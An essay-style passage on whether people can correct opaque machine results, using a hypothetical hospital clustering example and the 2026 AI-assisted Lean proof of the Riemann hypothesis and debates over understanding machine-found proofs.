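David Auerbach, a writer and former Google engineer, questions whether people should expect transparency. In Communications of the ACM's *Bitwise*, he observes that people treat each other as black boxes. They communicate through language, although nobody can fully explain how it works or predict whether a companion is about to say that it is raining. He suggests that people and machines could remain opaque to each other and still correct each other.

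People can correct one another without looking inside each other's heads. A doctor can tell a colleague that she has misread a chart, and the colleague can check the chart, admit the mistake or defend her reading. This depends on a shared language and on the colleague's willingness to change her mind. Auerbach notes that a machine may offer nothing comparable. Advertisers sort people into categories such as "young women who travel to Greece", which anyone can understand and dispute. He asks what a category could mean to the people in it if a program had created it and given it no description.

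### A group of patients without a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital runs a clustering program on the records of 5,000 patients with long-term breathlessness. The program puts patients with similar records together, without being given any diagnoses. It produces four groups. Three correspond roughly to asthma, chronic lung disease and heart failure. The fourth contains 300 patients and matches no known diagnosis.

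People influenced this result before anyone saw it, because "similar" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare patients. Take three of them:

| Patient | Inflammation score | Hospital visits last year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 1 |

If one visit counts as much as one point of inflammation, A is 6 away from B and 5 away from C, so a program making two groups will put A with C. If the analyst counts each visit as half a point, A is 3 away from B and the program will group them instead. Ratti is right that people make these choices and that colleagues can trace them. But an analyst who accepted the software's default scale may not have realised that she was deciding which patients belong together.

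Somebody then has to name the fourth group. *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a real case in adults with asthma. The researchers built existing medical knowledge into their model so that its groups would correspond to T2-high asthma, a recognised form of the disease. They found a subgroup with biological signs of that form and heavy use of healthcare and medication, and described it as suggestive of "uncontrolled T2-high" asthma. Guiding the model addresses Humphreys's translation problem in advance, though it probably makes a wholly unfamiliar group harder to find.

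The word "uncontrolled" is an interpretation. Heavy use of healthcare may mean that treatment is failing, or that a patient lives near a clinic or has good insurance. Under Razeghi's approach, analysts would write down at least three readings of the hospital's fourth group: that these patients share an unrecognised disease, that their doctors order unusual combinations of tests, or that they have trouble getting ordinary care and so arrive at hospital more often. The analysts can check each reading. If the third is right, for instance, the group should shrink when they leave out hospital visits.

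A convincing name is poor evidence that a group is real. Clustering programs usually produce groups even from data that has none. The hospital could shuffle each measurement separately among the patients, so that no patient's values belonged together, then run the program again and ask doctors to name those groups too, without telling them which groups came from the shuffled data. If the doctors, or a language model, gave the false groups equally plausible names, the fourth group's name would be very weak evidence that the group is real.

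Patient groups found by clustering can be used as a reason for further study or, more boldly, for treating the groups differently. *A Multi-Dimensional Clustering Approach for Identifying Inborn Errors of Immunity* (2026) judged clusters of patients by clinical as well as statistical measures, and treated several distinct clusters within one disease as a reason for "further evaluation". *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research on intensive-care records, describes a study that clustered patients with sepsis into groups with different death rates and responses to treatment. The review takes this as support for tailoring their care.

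Records alone can easily mislead people about a treatment's effect. Suppose 100 of the 300 patients in the hospital's fourth group are severely ill and 200 are mildly ill. Severe patients have a 40% chance of dying and mild ones a 5% chance, and a drug changes neither risk. Doctors gave the drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Of these 100 patients, 33 die (32 severe and 1 mild). Of the other 200, 17 die (8 severe and 9 mild). The death rate is 33% with the drug and 8.5% without it, so the drug looks deadly although it has no effect. To justify withholding it, the hospital would need a trial, or at least a careful comparison of equally ill patients. This is link uncertainty again, and it would remain even if everyone understood the clustering program perfectly.

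People can reject the group in different ways. The analysts can discard the clustering and try another, a hospital committee can refuse to use it, and a doctor can disregard it for one patient. A doctor with Stuart's kind of skill will know when to do this, for example when a patient made most of his visits while his local surgery was closed. The patient can explain this to her, and they can correct each other as people ordinarily do, but he cannot correct the group itself. If his insurer also receives the label, he may not know there is anything to dispute.

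### When the role is only nominal

Formally, then, people name the group, decide what it justifies and can reject it. One objection is that this may describe their assigned roles more accurately than their daily work.

Lack of time is often the first obstacle to judging a machine's result. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines Humphreys opacity as the inability to survey the steps of a process in time for the person who has to decide. By this definition, the clustering could be transparent to an analyst who has a month and opaque to a doctor who has ten minutes. Suppose the doctor sees 30 patients a day and disagrees with the program about three of them. If she can accept a label with one click but must spend 15 minutes justifying each rejection, disagreeing will take her 45 minutes a day. She may well reject fewer labels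 than she thinks are wrong, and the hospital may then cite the low rejection rate as evidence that its doctors agree with the program.

Even specialists may lack the skill or means to check a model's results. Styger and colleagues hold scientists responsible for checking their models for bias, but admit that researchers who rely on other organisations' models find it nearly impossible to examine every source of bias. The largest models are too big for most laboratories to train or analyse, and some companies allow access only through their own interfaces. Making scientists responsible is a weak safeguard when they cannot carry out the checks. A doctor who trained after the hospital adopted the four groups might also struggle to check them, since she would have little practice in assessing breathless patients without them.

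Others have the time and knowledge to disagree but lack the authority. A nurse may notice that most of the fourth group come from one housing estate with damp flats, but be unable to report this to anyone who could change the label. Patients also know things about their own visits that are not in any record. Razeghi's procedure requires an accountable person to authorise each interpretation. A record of who signed does not show whether that person could have refused, and if she could not, the procedure mainly determines who gets blamed.

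The objection refutes any claim that people keep control simply because a person signs at the end. Ratti also rejects that claim. But the objection does not show that control is impossible. The obstacles all come from how an institution arranges its work, and a hospital could make rejecting a label as quick as accepting it, give the nurse a way to reach the committee, and tell patients which group they are in and why. A small clinic that buys its software from a large company could do less, because it could not change the groups and might not learn how the company made them.

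A hospital can also test whether its doctors really make the decisions. Each month, it could have experienced doctors assess a random sample of patients, with enough time and without seeing the program's label, and count how often they disagree with it. If they disagree with one label in ten during these reviews but doctors reject only one in a hundred in daily practice, most disagreement goes unrecorded, and the program is deciding cases that the doctors are supposed to decide.

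## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026: verified but not yet understood

Mathematicians can sometimes check a machine's result completely within a day, even if none of them understands it, whereas a hospital may need months of new evidence to find out whether a program has identified a real group of patients. In November 2026, mathematicians did this with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

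### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for how many to expect. It predicts about 78,628 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is always less than

√*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π

once *x* is above 2,657. For one million, that limit is about 550.

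Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here *s* is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a value only if the real part is above 1, but a standard method extends the function to other values of *s*. The function relates to primes because the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ), for each prime *p*.

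Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to *x*, and the ripple's size grows roughly like *x* raised to the zero's real part. If *x* is a trillion, *x* to the power 0.5 is a million, but *x* to the power 0.75 is a billion. Even one zero with a real part above 1/2 would therefore allow a much larger gap between the count and the formula's estimate. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over the count of primes.

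### How a computer checks a proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis, which concerns, for example, primes that end in a particular digit. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

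This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the theorem that if *m* is twice some whole number *a*, and *n* is twice some whole number *b*, then *m* + *n* is twice *a* + *b*. The last line is the proof. It uses `rw`, short for "rewrite", to replace *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then multiply out the bracket on the right, so that both sides become 2*a* + 2*b*. Without `hn`, the two sides would not match, and Lean would report an error.

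Lean translates such instructions into elementary steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules. This check does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the steps. A proof of 17 million lines takes much longer to check than this one, but the procedure is the same.

The kernel can't check whether the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone had let *a* and *b* be fractions. Then 3 would count as even, because it is twice 1.5, and Lean would accept a proof of a true but useless theorem. So people have to read the statement, which is usually much easier than reading the proof. In a Lean problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis is a single line that refers to a definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library. It is followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing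 proof.

That definition was in place well before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the hypothesis to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

### The checks of November 2026

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

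The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions on 21 November. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one Mathlib defines. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities wrote, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct."

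In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof. It would be just as certain if Claude had produced a thousand wrong proofs first, because the certainty comes from the checkers and the statement of the theorem. A hospital can't check a sepsis model's score this way, because the model gives no derivation. The hospital has to rely on the model's record, which, unlike a theorem, can go out of date.

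We can be certain only of what is in the Lean code. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came with both a written argument and a Lean version, and showed that the two do not correspond. Successfully checking the Lean version therefore does not verify the written argument. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it came without a written argument.

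### Knowledge by reasoning alone

The Riemann proof, like that of the four-colour theorem, raises the question of whether people know the result by reasoning alone. Duede and Davey, who wrote before the Riemann proof existed, deny that a neural network's answer can give such knowledge by itself, but they also describe a case that closely fits the proof.

Suppose a language model stores a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. If the proof is in a strict logical form, people can write a checker that goes through it as a person would. At any moment they could say what the checker is doing, for example that it is checking step 15,435, which infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". If it reaches the end without finding an error, they know by reasoning alone that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. Duede and Davey conclude that the model's opacity is harmless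 here, because the knowledge comes from the checker.

One could object that the events of November looked more like science, since dozens of people repeated the same run on different machines and compared results, much as physicists repeat an experiment. Duede and Davey answer similar worries about the four-colour proof by arguing that such tests establish that the machine is really carrying out the reasoning, without becoming premises of the proof. That seems right for people who know how the kernel works. But most mathematicians have never studied it, so they know the Riemann hypothesis is true partly because others have told them.

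### What proofs are for

Duede also wrote, with De Toffoli, the best-known complaint about the proof, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be shareable and intelligible. A traditional proof contains ideas that mathematicians can explain to one another and reuse, and a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. Formal proofs have long seemed the ideal because a machine can check them. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

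This is compatible with Duede's paper with Davey, since someone can know that a theorem is true and still lack the ideas that make it true. But the earlier paper weakens one reason for wanting intelligible proofs, which is that a mathematician can check them without trusting anyone else. A mathematician who understands the checker doesn't have to trust anyone else either. The case for intelligibility then has to rest on the insight it gives people.

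A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also depended on one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the proof was circular.

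Other people hold that a checked proof settles the question even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and those results now hold unconditionally. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held. The test is now certain to be right, and people can use it without following Alpöge's proof.

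Henry Cohn doubts that people can separate answers from understanding so neatly. He argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Miller's test supports both sides, since its users need only the answer, but Miller had to understand a good deal about the hypothesis to see that a test for primes could depend on it.

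The proof also established hundreds of theorems that had depended on the hypothesis, so "empty" is too harsh a word for it. But many mathematicians had wanted a proof because they expected to learn something about primes from it, and by November they had not yet done so. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares them to scientists who can predict something without understanding it.

### What mathematicians understood by December

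McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this proof last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof's broad route became clear quickly. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets it out in three stages. The first is an estimate showing that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^1.5. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums over that limit, so no such zeros exist. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left, because each would have a partner on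 the right.

Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The estimate is the difficult part. It uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof chains about √*x* of these lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million. Zador used AI to sort the proof's steps into 35 fields of mathematics and found them spread over the equivalent of 12, more than in any of the four other proofs in the comparison. As far as mathematicians could tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

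Much of the early work went into shortening the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000. The compact version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Rubinstein had also released a 265-page guide, but it reduces the main estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola states which steps it still assumes. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

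So people could follow the plan of the argument, but they relied on the Lean code for the central estimate. The company Axiom nevertheless extended the method to another version of the hypothesis within ten days, assuming three published theorems. This suggests that people can build on a proof before they fully understand it, at least with help from AI.

### Tao's case for digestion

Terence Tao had warned of a verified proof that nobody could explain. In a lecture in July and then in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he argued that solving a problem is only the first of five stages. Mathematicians also have to verify the solution, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work, and give it a place in the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the others. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up faster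 than people can absorb them. He would give less credit for being first and more for what he calls proof digestion, meaning exposition, refereeing and the search for the right proof.

He also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This is sensible as a rule for awarding credit, but if it had applied to publishing in November, Alpöge would have kept his proof to himself until he could explain it, and Rubinstein and the others could not have started to explain it.

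Tao's own example of digestion concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which was about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of complex numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches small volumes around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, nearby points have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then even distant points have different outputs, and another polynomial map can undo the first. The exponential function, which is not a polynomial, gives nearby numbers different outputs, but it gives 1 for both 0 and 2π*i*.

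In July 2026, mathematicians learned that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample with three variables. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*a*, *b*, *c*), where

*a* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*b* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*c* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in a few minutes, so the conjecture was clearly false. But Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample looked like a miracle. A determinant of this kind could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

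Others soon explained the example geometrically. Tao rewrote their explanation using less advanced mathematics and as few coincidences as he could. He replaced the space of points (*x*, *y*, *z*) with an equivalent shape inside a five-dimensional space, and looked for a map on it that sends nearby points to different places but some distant points to the same place.

A change of variables shows where the cancellation comes from. When *x* is not zero, let *r* = *y* + 1/*x*. Substituting this into the formulas gives

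*P*(*r*) = *cr*³ − 2*r*² + *br* − 2*a* = 0, and *x* = 2/*P*′(*r*)

where *P*′(*r*) is the slope of *P* at *r*. A point (*x*, *y*, *z*) therefore amounts to a cubic equation together with one of its roots. The map keeps the equation, through *a*, *b* and *c*, but discards the root. For the output (−1, −1, 1), the equation is *r*³ − 2*r*² − *r* + 2 = 0. It has three roots, and each gives a different starting point:

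| Root *r* | Starting point (*x*, *y*, *z*) | Output (*a*, *b*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1/3, −4, 27) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 2, 9) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 2 | (2/3, 1/2, −9/8) | (−1, −1, 1) |

Since *x* = 2/*P*′(*r*), the slope at the chosen root is never zero. The root therefore moves smoothly when the coefficients change a little, so the map can be undone near each point, and the determinant is not zero there. When *x* = 0, a short calculation shows that the determinant is −2. A polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant, and this one fact explains why all 1,329 terms cancel.

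Someone who understands this can answer new questions. Suppose the cubic has a double root and one ordinary root. The slope at the double root is zero, so no starting point corresponds to it, and only one point has that output. Someone who had only verified the determinant would not know why.

This counterexample was easy to digest because the whole of it fits on three lines. Two weeks later, Tao wrote about a counterexample to another conjecture, about shifted copies of a function, and called his account only *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026). Even the compact version of the Riemann proof is much longer than either counterexample.

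### Whether AI could do the digesting

AI already does much of this work. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's guide at his direction, and Claude helped shorten the proof. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, says in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts, as Tao disclosed.

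Weinreich compares this with a trick in which a chess novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich also argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, and that closely reading someone else's is no substitute.

Tao has a related worry about polished AI writing. As a young man, he came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers. A human author's awkward passages often show where the difficulty is. But AI-written proofs tend to explain trivial steps at length and new ideas only briefly, and smoother prose could make the difficult steps even harder to spot.

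The experiments on explanations also suggest that readers may think they understand something because the explanation is fluent. But Weinreich goes too far in treating authorship as essential to understanding, since students have always learned mathematics from books they did not write. A better test of whether readers understand the counterexample is whether they can answer a question the text leaves out, such as what happens when the cubic has a double root.

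Etingof and Gerovitch, two MIT writers whom McBurnett quotes, imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found proofs into forms that people can follow, with mathematicians as interpreters. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also expects mathematicians to build fewer proofs and interpret more, but thinks people will still judge which ideas are deep or worth understanding. A model could produce such judgments too, and some would probably be good. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, a model can't do the understanding for them, and they have a reason to decide for themselves what they want to understand.

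Mathematicians will have to choose which proofs to study, because there are already too many to digest. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, many of them hard to follow. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. Weinreich suggests that journals could let mathematicians co-own a paper if they demonstrate full command of it, which is close to Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk. Weinreich admits that fully explaining one paper can take an entire graduate course. At that rate, mathematicians would leave most machine-made proofs unexplained, and the ones they chose to study would largely determine which ideas their students learned.
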